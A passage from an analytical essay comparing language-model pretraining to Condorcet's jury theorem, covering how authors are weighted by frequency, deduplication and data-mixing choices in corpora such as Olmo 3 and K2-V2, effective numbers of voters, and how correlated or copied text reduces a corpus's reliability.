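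Other experiments suggest that a model can learn to discount a source during training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked statements with one of two random strings. Statements marked with the first string always agreed with other training text, and those marked with the second never did. When the model later trained on new statements, it absorbed more from those marked with the first string. The effect was small, and the model partly absorbed the unreliable statements too. In a related experiment, *Taken out of context* (2023) found that models trained on two conflicting sources learned to give the more reliable source's answer.

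In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it matched the rest of the training data. In a real corpus, such a source may still be wrong, because one that repeats a widespread mistake also matches much of the rest.

The objection is strongest for fiction, where the cues are plentiful. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked a model with 8 billion parameters whether various things were real or fictional. The model could tell real things from well-known inventions such as Hogwarts, and it kept most of this ability after further training on documents that presented thousands of false claims as true. A novel in the corpus is therefore unlikely to make such a model treat Hogwarts as real. But a novelist's passing remark about arthritis would be much harder to recognise as invention.

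### Representing beliefs without counting them

A model can represent what different writers believe without knowing how many people believe it. Let $c$ be the text so far and $a$ a kind of writer who might have produced it. The probability of a yes is then an average over the possible writers:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\, p(\text{yes} \mid a, c).$$

In a model that infers the writer, $p(a \mid c)$ changes with the preceding text, so it is not the size of a voting bloc. In a headcount, each bloc's size would be its share of the people behind the corpus, which stays the same whatever text came before. Suppose that 80% of those people believe the knuckle claim. After a page in the style of a rheumatology textbook, the probability that the writer is a sceptic may be 90%, and the most likely answer is no. After a page of family reminiscences, the most likely answer may be yes,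 though the same 80% believe the claim in both cases.

Real models behave like this. Andreas describes a test on TruthfulQA in which a prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained any facts about the questions. Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern with their medical claims. General-purpose models supported a claim in 10% of their answers when asked whether there was any evidence for it, and in 31% when asked, as a believer might ask, how the supposed effect worked.

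To study how a model chooses between answers, Joshi and colleagues also trained a small network on arithmetic in which some labelled writers used the correct meaning of each symbol and others used a false one. Classifiers could recover both the correct and the false result from the network's internal state far more often than the result of an unrelated operation, whichever kind of writer came first in the equation. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both results and then picks the one that suits the writer. That choice need not depend on the number of writers on each side. Real text rarely labels its writers so clearly, and the researchers leave open whether large models work the same way.

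One could try to get a count by prompting a model to answer as a thousand different people and adding up the replies. This might even include people who never write, if the model can predict their views from what others take for granted. But whoever writes the prompts decides who is in the electorate, and the replies are one model's predictions about those people. If the model is wrong about what farmers think, it will probably be wrong for every farmer on the list.

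The weighted vote over documents that Owain Evans describes would not be a count of judgments either, because the documents would include novels, advertisements and exam papers, whatever weight each author gets. Evans considers this picture of models inaccurate because they can also solve elementary mathematics problems that no document contains.

The objection shows that next-token training can make a model sensitive to what writers believe, which partly solves the problem of satire, quotations and denials. But Andreas argues that when people with incompatible beliefs wrote the corpus, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition, and he does not claim that it holds their combined verdict. If a model answers correctly because it has recognised the kind of writer who tends to be right, the number of writers explains little of its success.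 Such a model could give the answer of a well-informed minority however many other people were mistaken, which is impossible under majority rule.

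## One vote per person, and how training weights authors

Every voter in Condorcet's theorem has one vote. Since the voters are all equally competent, no vote is better evidence than another, and no other way of counting improves on majority rule. When competence varies, giving more weight to the more competent voters can make the group's decision more accurate.

Suppose three jurors judge independently, one with a competence of 0.9 and the other two with 0.6 each. All three are right with probability 0.324, the strong juror and exactly one of the others are right with probability 0.432, and only the two weaker jurors are right with probability 0.036. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.792, which is lower than the strong juror's 0.9.

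### The best weights

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the rule that makes such a group as accurate as possible. Each voter gets the weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the group chooses the answer with the greater total weight. The rule assumes that voters are independent and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. It often goes by the name of Nitzan and Paroush, who published a proof in 1982.

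The formula follows from how independent pieces of evidence combine. A guilty vote from the strong juror is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, so it multiplies the odds of guilt by nine. A not-guilty vote from a weaker juror divides the odds by 1.5. If the strong juror votes guilty and the other two vote not guilty, the odds of guilt are $9/(1.5 \times 1.5)$, or four to one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the calculation a weighted vote. With natural logarithms, the strong juror's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has a weight of 0.41, so the weaker two can never outvote the strong one, and the jury is right with probability 0.9.

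Weaker voters can still be useful. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two people have a competence of 0.9 and three have 0.6. The probability of a correct decision is 0.900 if one of the strongest members decides alone, 0.877 if all five votes count equally, and 0.927 under the best weighting. With that weighting, the two strong voters decide when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. The formula gives each strong voter 5.4 times the weight of a weak one, but the weights need not be exact, since a ratio of about 1.6 produces the same decisions. Shapley and Grofman add that in large groups, giving each person one vote may come close to the best rule.

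A voter's weight depends only on that voter's competence, and it grows slowly. Someone with a competence of 0.9 should get the same weight as 5.4 people at 0.6, someone at 0.99 the same as 11, and someone at 0.999 the same as 17. A voter with a competence below one half has a negative weight, so the group should count that vote for the other answer.

The rule is still in use. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions. With equal weights, the combination scored about 71%, below the best single model's 75%. Weights based on log-odds raised the score to 76.9%. Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, for which the weight is $\log\bigl(p\,m/(1-p)\bigr)$, where $m$ is the number of wrong answers. A voter who is right 40% of the time among three answers therefore has a positive weight,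 which is consistent with List and Goodin's result for plurality rule.

Giving authors unequal weight in a language model's training is therefore a fault only if the weights have little to do with who is right. Otherwise, it might even improve on Condorcet's rule of one vote per person.

### The average that training aims at

*Transcendence* works out the simplest case, in which every expert is equally likely to have written any given passage. The model with the lowest loss then reproduces the plain average of the experts' answers. The paper leaves unequal probabilities to later work, but including them requires only one more quantity.

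Let $c$ be a context, for example a text that has just asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Let $n_i(c)$ be the number of times author $i$ wrote in that context, and $f_i(y \mid c)$ the share of those times when the author continued with $y$. If the model gives $y$ the probability $q(y \mid c)$, the loss from this context is

$$L(c) = -\sum_i n_i(c) \sum_y f_i(y \mid c)\,\log q(y \mid c).$$

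As before, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the overall frequencies, which one can now break down by author:

$$q^*(y \mid c) = \frac{\sum_i n_i(c)\, f_i(y \mid c)}{\sum_j n_j(c)}.$$

Each author's weight is thus their share of the passages in the context. Abreu and colleagues use a similar average, whose weights also vary with the context, but their simulated experts normally all write the same total amount.

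Training gives two authors who write equally often the same weight, even if one is nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong. It also cannot give an author negative weight. Shapley and Grofman's rule makes use of a reliably mistaken voter by counting the vote for the other side, but training on a false statement raises the probability of that falsehood in its context. Removing an author's text would only reduce the author's weight to zero.

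A real model only approximates this average, but the weights in it are what one has to compare with one vote each.

### Length, repetition and topic salience

Some authors write long texts, some answer the same question repeatedly, and some write on a subject that others ignore. These practices affect $n_i(c)$ differently, though each can look like extra influence.

A longer text adds more penalties to the loss, because each token adds one. In the corpus that *K2-V2* (2025) documents for an open model of the same name, the median web page has 330 words, while a collection of old public-domain books averages 69,000 words per book. One of those books contributes about 200 times as many penalties as a typical page. But if it mentions knuckle cracking once, it contributes one answer to that question, just as a one-line forum post does. The rest of the book affects what the model learns about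 other subjects.

Repetition does add answers. A person who makes the same claim in a hundred posts has $n_i(c) = 100$, which the rule of one vote each is supposed to prevent. *Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Users' Topic Interests in Online Forums* found several users who replied more than 500 times to posts on one topic. The most active user wrote about 1,500 replies on six topics. Those replies presumably did not all answer one question, but a person who argues about one subject that often will state the same view many times.

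Topic salience concerns how much people write about a subject and who writes about it. The total amount cancels out of the formula. If everyone who discusses knuckles wrote ten times as much, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow tenfold and the best prediction would stay the same. A real model would probably learn the frequencies better from the larger sample, however. Who writes does affect the best prediction, because people who never write about a subject have no weight on it, and those who do may have an unusual reason for writing.

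*Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a group whose 774 members had joined because of narcolepsy after Pandemrix, a swine flu vaccine. People who had the vaccine and felt fine would have had little cause to join or to write about it anywhere. Among those who did join, a few started many of the discussions, which added to the skew. Nearly two thirds of the members never started a discussion, while ten members started 42% of the 1,671 discussions and one person started 107.

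### A hundred people and one enthusiast

Suppose that 100 people each write once about knuckle cracking. Sixty say correctly that it does not cause arthritis, and forty say that it does. One more person writes a hundred posts, all saying that it does. Then 60 of the 101 people (59%) are right, but only 60 of the 200 texts (30%) are. A base model that matched the frequencies in the texts would give the false answer a probability of 0.7, and at a low sampling temperature it would almost always produce that answer.

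A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish shows how much such weights shrink a group. If the voters are independent and all have competence $p$, the weighted share of correct votes has the variance $p(1-p)\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. With $n$ equal votes it would be $p(1-p)/n$. The two are the same when $n$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This is the effective number of voters. In the example it is $200^2/(100 \times 1^2 + 100^2)$, or about four.

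The result of the vote can be even less reliable than that number suggests. If all 101 people had a competence of 0.6 and one vote each, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time. But when the enthusiast has 100 of the 200 votes, the others can only force a tie, and only if they all disagree with the enthusiast. The result is therefore right about 60% of the time, compared with 65% for three voters with one vote each.

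Unequal weights matter much less in a large crowd where nobody has a big share of the total. If 10,000 people write once and 1,000 others write ten times each, the effective number is about 3,600. With a competence of 0.6, that is more than enough to make a correct majority very likely. The jury theorem's conclusion still holds with unequal weights if the effective number keeps growing with the crowd and the heavy writers are as competent as everyone else.

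### How unequal the writing is

*Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) counted comments on Reddit, a discussion site whose text also appears in training corpora. In an average month of 2021, about ten million users commented in some 200,000 communities. About half of these users commented only once, and the most active 20% wrote 84% of all comments.

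These shares put a ceiling on the effective number of voters. If everyone in the most active fifth wrote the same amount, and everyone in the other four-fifths wrote the same smaller amount, Kish's formula would give 28% of the headcount. Activity also varies enormously within each group, which lowers the figure further. Ten million people could still amount to a great many effective voters, though there might be very few on a single narrow question.

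Machado and colleagues also found that bigger communities are more unequal, though inequality levels off in the very largest. In their fitted curve, monthly comments per person rise from about two in a community of 100 commenters to about eight in one of 100,000, and a shrinking share of users produces much of the activity. The pattern disappeared when the researchers assembled artificial communities by drawing users at random, which suggests that it is not simply due to big communities being more likely to include a few extremely active users.

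In Condorcet's theorem, each new voter reduces the influence of every existing voter. On Reddit, however, the share of the busiest users tends to grow as the number of users grows. These figures are limited because they cover all subjects together and count accounts, and one person may have several accounts.

*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) reports an experiment that was closer to a jury, because the researchers set the questions. They recruited 520 people in the United States, placed them in six private Reddit communities and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. 189 participants never commented. The other 331 wrote 5,819 comments, an average of about 17 each, with a standard deviation of 19 and a maximum of 114.

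That is enough to apply Kish's formula, which is equivalent to $n/(1 + s^2/m^2)$, where $m$ is the average and $s$ the standard deviation. Of the 520 potential voters, 331 wrote, and together they have the statistical weight of about 150 equally weighted writers. This calculation pools all 20 issues, and the number for any single issue could be lower.

The inequality was hard to remove. Oswald and colleagues offered members of two communities two dollars for each day they wrote a serious comment, which made participation somewhat more equal. In two other communities, reminders to stay civil and on topic made no difference to how evenly people took part.

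### How developers reset the weights

Developers do not train a model on the web as it stands. They decide which texts to keep and how often to use each one, and every such decision changes the weights in the average. Ettinger and colleagues give the figures for the web pages in Olmo 3's corpus:

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, length, language and other faults | 38.8 billion |
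| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of long repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The first filters give no weight to some authors, including most who do not write in English. The pages came from 104 separate crawls, and removing copies (deduplication) keeps a page from counting more just because a crawler visited it more often.

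Deduplication gives each distinct text one vote, so a person who writes several texts can still have several votes. If the enthusiast posted the same page a hundred times, deduplication removes 99 copies and the truth's share returns to 59%, but if the enthusiast wrote a new post each time, all hundred remain. The last step in the table removes only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, roughly a paragraph, so it doesn't remove a one-sentence claim that someone repeats in many different posts.

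The developers of *K2-V2* also remove duplicates, but then give some of the weight back. They regard the number of copies as an indirect sign of quality. A web document with two to five copies gets a weight of 3, one with up to a hundred copies gets 5, one with up to a thousand gets 8, and anything above that gets 10. The largest groups of copies turned out to be mostly boilerplate, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions, so the sign can mislead, although texts with more than a thousand copies make up only about 0.01% of the final mix. Copying between different authors is a matter of independence, but a single author's copies show how much depends on the developer's choice:

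| What happens to the enthusiast's hundred posts | Their total weight | Truth's share | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them stay in the corpus | 100 | 30% | 4 |
| They are identical, and one copy stays | 1 | 59% | 101 |
| They are identical, and K2-V2's weights apply | 5 | 57% | 88 |

After deduplication, Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics and trained many small models on different mixtures of them. They then chose the proportions they expected to give the best results on a set of test questions. This gave much more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software. Within each topic, a classifier scored every page for quality, and the better pages could appear up to seven times. In the researchers' example, the top 5% of pages appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. Two people who each wrote one page on the same subject could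 therefore have weights of seven and zero.

Whole sources changed weight too. A collection of mathematical web pages grew from 34 billion to 152 billion tokens through repetition, while the general web pages shrank from 8.1 trillion to 4.5 trillion. Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the resulting data, and the mathematical pages had about 60 times as many tokens.

A quality filter can change the mix of subjects even if nobody intends it to. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) compared the pages that two common filters select with the pages they started from. One filter, FineWeb-Edu, selects for educational value but also favours certain topics and kinds of page. Copying its proportions of topics and formats, without scoring individual pages, reproduced up to 84% of the filter's improvement. Wettig and colleagues also found that the best proportions depended on the test, with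 more science and technology pages for a test of academic knowledge and more home and hobbies pages for a test of common sense.

Developers also have language models rewrite human text. For Olmo 3's second stage, Ettinger and colleagues selected Reddit communities on academic subjects and had a model turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. These questions came to 5.9 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Wikipedia had in the whole first stage. They made up about 6% of the second stage, but an author's weight depends on the context, and this share understates the Reddit users' weight on multiple-choice questions, which few people on the web write. When a user asks one, the closest passages in the corpus may go back to a fairly small number of Reddit users.

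In *K2-V2*, documents with machine-written questions and answers attached account for about 16% of the mix. The developers had a model generate the questions and answers from pages that had passed a quality filter, which tended to favour longer pages. The people who wrote those pages therefore had their statements repeated in a new form. A second model checked a sample of the pairs and judged that the source page supported over 95% of them, but a pair that faithfully repeated a page's mistake could still pass this check.

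Evidence from Wettig and colleagues suggests that the developers' weights are better than those of the raw web. They trained billion-parameter models on differently selected text and tested them on nine sets of questions. Average accuracy was 51.6% with the unselected corpus, 54.2% with the FineWeb-Edu filter, and 56.2% with the filter combined with a better mixture of topics and formats. This fits the theory that good unequal weights beat a plain count. But the weights apply to kinds of page, and a kind of page can be more useful on average without its authors being right about a given question. The examples of high-quality text used to train Olmo 3's classifier came partly from a forum for simple explanations and from conversations with chatbots, so a clear, friendly explanation could score well even if it were mistaken.

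### Do experts write more on their own subject?

A defender of the jury comparison might argue that unequal weights help because people write most about what they know. Lawyers write about law and cryptographers about cryptography, so an average weighted by frequency would favour the experts on each subject.

Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and give a condition for it. Take two authors $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be how well each does on question $x$, and let $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ be their shares of the text on it. For the model to outdo both authors, it is necessary that, averaged over the test questions,

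$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\bigr] > 0.$$

The model can beat the better of the two authors only if whoever is better on a question tends to write more about it. The two shares add up to one, so the left side is exactly twice the model's lead over the average of the two authors. That lead must be positive for the model to beat the better one.

Suppose that half of the questions concern law and half cryptography, and that a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% on the other, so each is right 70% of the time overall. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that samples answers in proportion to how often they appear in the texts is also right 70% of the time. If the lawyer instead writes 90% of the law texts and the cryptographer 90% of the cryptography texts, the model's accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5$,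 or 86%, which is higher than either author's even though there is no majority vote.

In simulations with invented facts, Abreu and colleagues found that models could become highly accurate even when each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided that there were enough authors and that they wrote mostly about what they knew. The second condition is demanding. If one author in ten knows a fact, and each of the others writes about it a fifth as often as each author who knows it, only 36% of the texts give the true answer. That answer could still win a plurality if the mistakes were spread across many different wrong answers, as random errors in a simulation tend to be, but Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions.

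The evidence on who writes most gives little reason to think that real authors keep to their own subjects. Among the people who commented in the experiment by Oswald and colleagues, men wrote more comments, as did those who were more interested in politics, those who said they often commented online and those who thought the rest of the group ignorant. People interested in politics may well know more about it, but thinking others ignorant is a poor sign of knowledge. The study did not measure whether the comments were correct. Sellers also have reasons to write that are unrelated to competence. For example, commercial health sites were behind many of the false medical claims that Jia and colleagues studied.

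A small difference in competence can decide the outcome when activity is as unequal as on Reddit. Suppose that the most active fifth of people write 84% of the texts, and that the average competence of each group is as follows:

| Competence of the active fifth | Competence of everyone else | People who are right | Texts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 48% | 58% |
| 0.45 | 0.60 | 57% | 47% |

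In the first case, the weights make the result correct even though most people are wrong. In the second, most people are right but most texts are wrong, and adding more people of the same kind makes the wrong result more certain.

Even an expert can have too much weight. Among people with a competence of 0.6, an expert at 0.99 deserves 11 votes. The expert would need a chance of error below one in a quadrillion to deserve a hundred. A hundred votes would be about right for the expert at 0.99 only if the others were at 0.51, barely better than chance. An author's hundredth post on a question also adds no new evidence unless something has changed the author's mind since the first.

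The reply is therefore strongest for technical subjects that few people without training write about, such as patent law and cipher design. Nearly everyone feels entitled to an opinion on diet, vaccines or politics, and how often they express it depends on temperament and motive as well as knowledge.

### What equal weight would take

Developers could give every author one vote on a question by dividing the loss on each passage by $n_i(c)$, the number of times its author wrote in that context. The enthusiast's hundred posts would then together count as one, and the best prediction would be the plain average in *Transcendence*. But developers would need to know who wrote each text and which texts answer the same question.

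Capping each author's text would be cruder but easier. If the corpus kept at most ten of the enthusiast's posts, 60 of the 110 texts would support the truth, and the effective number of voters would rise from four to about 60. Any cap below 20 would keep the true answer in the majority. Oswald and colleagues suggest similar measures for the discussions themselves, such as limiting how many comments a user may write per hour.

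Both methods require knowing who wrote each text. The Reddit data that Machado and colleagues used includes a username with every comment, so a cap by account would be possible there. Other sources lose this information or never had it. *K2-V2* replaces the usernames in a set of chat logs with placeholders to protect privacy, and joins each Stack Exchange question with its answers and comments into one document by several people. A Wikipedia article may have hundreds of authors. The web page filters that Ettinger and colleagues describe sort text by language, duplication, topic and quality, none of which identifies an author.

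Capping text by website would be simpler, since every page has an address. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million sites with fewer. But a cap by site would exclude most members of a large forum, and it would give dozens of votes to a company that runs dozens of small sites.

Even equal weights would fall short of the best weights, which require knowing each author's competence. Researchers can sometimes estimate competence without knowing the right answers. Grofman and colleagues describe marking a true-or-false exam without an answer key by scoring each candidate on how often they agree with the majority. Rozza and colleagues used a more elaborate version for their nine models, and weights based on agreement alone did about as well as weights based on marked answers.

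However, their models all answered the same long list of questions, whereas half of the people who comment on Reddit in a given month comment only once. Most authors leave too short a record to score. Rozza and colleagues' method also assumes that voters' errors are independent. If many authors shared a mistake, their agreement would count as evidence of competence.

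## Independent voters and copied text

The jury theorem requires voters to be independent. Two independent voters with a competence of 0.6 are both right with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. If two voters with that competence are both right more often, their correctness is positively correlated, and the second vote adds less information than the theorem assumes.

Independent voters can agree most of the time. Two voters who are each right 90% of the time, independently, give the same answer in 82% of cases, because both are usually right. Agreement between two authors therefore does not prove that one influenced the other. Being wrong together more often than their individual accuracy predicts suggests that they are not independent.

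### Correlation without contact

Voters can fail to be independent even if they have not talked to each other. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, describes a disagreement about whether discussion undermines independence. The philosopher John Rawls thought that votes are clearly not independent, because discussion influences them. Jeremy Waldron saw a problem only where one voter chooses an answer just because another voter did.

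Voters who never meet can also fail the independence condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish causal independence, where opinions do not affect each other, from the probabilistic independence that jury theorems use. They imagine jurors who think better of a defendant when the weather is sunny. If one juror votes "innocent", the sun is more likely to be shining, so another juror is more likely to vote "innocent" too.

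A hot courtroom could have a similar effect. Suppose jurors have a competence of 0.7 in a cool room and 0.5 in a hot one, and half of all trials take place in each, so their overall competence is 0.6. Two jurors in the same trial, if their votes are otherwise independent, are both right with probability $(0.7^2 + 0.5^2)/2 = 0.37$. If their votes were fully independent, the probability would be $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The difference of 0.01 is the covariance. If the two were always right or wrong together, the covariance would be $0.6 - 0.36 = 0.24$. Dividing 0.01 by 0.24 gives a correlation of about 0.04.

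The correlation disappears once we know the temperature. In a hot room, each juror is right with probability 0.5, and both are right with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The jurors are independent conditional on the temperature, which is their common cause. Dietrich and Spiekermann build on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that things which do not affect each other are independent given all their common causes.

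The truth is itself a common cause of votes. If a defendant is guilty, competent jurors will tend to vote "guilty", so their votes are correlated. This correlation doesn't violate the theorem's independence condition, which applies to whether each juror is right, not to how each juror votes. Many modern versions therefore require votes to be independent only given the true answer. But votes can still be correlated given the true answer if they have other causes in common.

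The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several other common causes that can make votes dependent: shared evidence, a shared language, shared concepts and methods, and surroundings such as noise or heat. Many writers in a corpus share all of these except surroundings. Two people on different continents may have read the same news report or learned biology from the same syllabus. English speakers learn to call a certain illness a cold long before they learn what causes it. Conditioning on these causes would make the writers' independence plausible, but the theorem would then require them to be competent under each set of causes, including misleading evidence.

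### What a correlated crowd is worth

Even a weak correlation shrinks a large crowd. Let $r$ be the average correlation over all pairs of voters. The share of correct votes then has the variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

The 1 in the bracket comes from the voters taken singly and the rest from the pairs. For independent voters $r$ is zero and the variance is $p(1-p)/n$, as before. The effective number of voters is therefore

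$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

With 1,000 voters and $r = 0.1$, the effective number is $1000/100.9$, or about 10. With the same correlation, a hundred voters give about 9 and a million give about 10. The effective number never exceeds $1/r$, however large the group is.

A correlation of 0.1 makes a large group's vote much less reliable because each pair of voters adds a little to the variance, and a thousand voters form 499,500 pairs. In the courtroom example, where the correlation is only 0.04, no jury of any size is more reliable than 24 independent jurors.

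This reduction adds to the one that unequal weights cause. A corpus could give each author one vote and still have very few effective voters if most authors relied on the same source.

### Copying an opinion leader

In 1989 the statisticians Boland, Proschan and Tong published a model in which the common cause is an opinion leader, who forms a view on the question but does not vote. Each voter adopts the leader's view with probability $\pi$ and otherwise relies on their own judgment. The voters decide separately whether to copy, and the leader is exactly as competent as they are. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, restates the model and works out the correlation.

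Copying does not change any voter's competence, because the leader is right as often as the voter would have been. But two voters both copy the leader with probability $\pi^2$, and then they are either both right or both wrong. Otherwise, at least one of them judges alone, and their votes are independent. The correlation between their votes is therefore $\pi^2$.

The table shows what this does to a very large group if everyone's competence, including the leader's, is 0.6:

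| Probability of copying | Correlation | Voters' competence when the leader is right | Voters' competence when the leader is wrong | Effective number, at most | How often a very large majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | no limit | almost always |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 100 | almost always |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 11 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

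If voters copy the leader three times in ten, a million of them are no more reliable than one. When the leader is wrong, copying lowers the voters' competence to 0.42, so the majority is wrong too. If they copy one time in ten, their competence stays above one half even when the leader is wrong, and the majority is right.

Karge gives a general limit on how often voters can copy the leader, which also applies to questions with more than two answers. Let $\Delta p$ be the probability that a voter judging alone chooses the correct answer, minus the probability that they choose the most likely wrong answer. Large groups succeed if $\pi$, the probability that a voter copies the leader, is below $\Delta p/(1+\Delta p)$, however bad the leader is. If voters have a competence of 0.6 on a two-answer question, $\Delta p$ is 0.2 and the limit is $0.2/1.2$, or one sixth. If their competence is 0.51,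 the limit is about 2%.

The table also shows that the effective number is only a rough guide to the majority's reliability. It describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but reliability depends on more than that. A majority of eleven independent voters with a competence of 0.6 would be right about 75% of the time, but the majority in the third row is right only 60% of the time. The majority in the second row, however, does better than a majority of a hundred independent voters would.

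### Can a corpus outgrow its correlations?

The tipping point shows that a large group's majority can still be reliable despite some dependence between voters. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives a more general condition that does not assume a single leader. If each voter on a yes-or-no question is more likely to be right than wrong by at least some fixed margin, the majority's probability of being right still converges to 1 as the group grows, provided that the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks to zero. Pivato credits Krishna Ladha with a similar 1992 result for two answers, and extends it to plurality rule and many other voting rules.

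The formula for the effective number shows why this works. Suppose the average correlation $r$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Among 10,000 voters, $r$ is 0.01 and the effective number is about 99. Among a million voters, $r$ is 0.001 and the effective number is about 1,000. The effective number grows much more slowly than the group, but it grows without limit. If $r$ stayed at 0.01, it could never exceed 100.

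Pivato shows that a social network can meet the condition. If each person's errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts, the average number of contacts has to grow more slowly than the population. In a network of a million people with a hundred contacts each, only about one pair in 10,000 is in contact. Even if contacts were always right or wrong together, the million people would be equivalent to about 9,900 independent voters. A few people may have a very large number of contacts, as long as the average stays low enough. The condition fails if any two people have the same fixed chance of being in contact however large the population becomes, because the average number of contacts then grows in proportion to the population.

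Errors that offset each other also help. If members of one political party tend to be wrong where members of another are right, the covariance between them is negative, which lowers the average covariance. According to Pivato, there can never be too much negative covariance.

Suppose that every text on a question repeats one of several independent sources, and that texts with the same source are right or wrong together. The average correlation between texts is then about the probability that two texts picked at random have the same source. With a thousand equally popular sources, that probability is one in a thousand, so a million texts are equivalent to a thousand independent voters. If the corpus doubles because people repeat the same sources, it is still equivalent to a thousand. To meet the condition, a corpus has to keep gaining new sources as it grows, and no source may keep a fixed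 share of the text. If 30% of the texts go back to one report, the correlation is at least 0.09, and the corpus is equivalent to at most 11 independent voters, even if all the other texts were written independently.

How much each new writer adds therefore depends on the question. Many people can report from their own experience whether coffee keeps them awake, so each new writer is partly a new source. But hardly anyone has compared the joints of people who crack their knuckles with those of people who don't, so more text on whether it causes arthritis mostly repeats the few who have. Pivato cites a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that if all voters draw on a small set of fallible sources, even a huge population is no more reliable than those sources.

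Pivato's condition, like Condorcet's, is sufficient but not necessary. In the opinion-leader model with $\pi = 0.1$, the correlation between voters never falls below 0.01, yet the probability that the majority is correct still approaches 1. The same could happen in a corpus with a persistent common source if most people who wrote on the question judged it for themselves and were accurate enough.

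### How text gets copied

Much of the copying on the web is routine. News agencies sell one report to many newspapers, which print it with few or no changes. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, so other websites carry the same entries. Textbook authors take figures from older textbooks. If an agency reporter misheard a number and 300 newspapers printed it, the corpus contains 300 texts that repeat one person's mistake.

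Removing exact copies and near-copies from the web pages collected for Olmo 3 eliminated about three quarters of the pages that had passed the first filters. That share overstates how much people copy from one another, because a crawler often collects the same page more than once.

Language models add another way to copy. A model's page about knuckles is based on what earlier authors wrote and whatever post-training changed, without anyone examining more joints. In the opinion-leader model, the language model is a leader and its pages are voters who always copy it. Developers add some machine-written text to the corpus themselves, such as the questions and answers in *K2-V2*. Website owners also publish machine-written pages, which crawlers collect along with everything else.

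Machine-written text can also turn a narrow majority into a wide one. Suppose that people have written 600 texts answering yes to a question and 400 answering no. A model trained on them and sampled at a very low temperature outputs yes every time. If 1,000 pages of its output enter the next corpus, 80% of the texts will answer yes instead of 60%. A model trained on that corpus will assign yes a higher probability, although no one has made a new judgment. This does little damage if the original majority was right, but it makes the mistake harder to correct if the majority was wrong.

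Deduplication removes copied wording, but it can miss the same claim repeated in different words. If 300 newspapers print a news agency's report, software can find the copies and keep one. But if 50 bloggers describe the report in their own words, all 50 posts may survive, even though they all depend on the same reporter. Deduplication may also miss copies made by a language model, which can rewrite a page in ten styles with hardly a sentence in common.

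Deduplication can also remove independent evidence. If a hundred people each try a recipe and post "Worked perfectly, thank you", they have made a hundred observations. Software that keeps one copy of each text discards 99 of them.

Better software might detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two authors who give the correct date of a battle may each have looked it up, but if both give the same wrong date, one probably copied the other or both copied a third. However, developers could use this clue only if they knew which dates were wrong.

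### Does a follower's opinion add evidence?

So far we have assumed that a copy adds no evidence beyond its source, but philosophers disagree about this. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice should choose between two experts who contradict each other, and whether it helps to count how many other experts side with each. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement gives us no further reason to accept it, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically gives us no more reason to believe it than hearing it from one of them.

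Goldman supports this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the leader's and the follower's believing it. Evidence favours $H$ to the extent that it is more likely if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false. For the two beliefs together, that ratio is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

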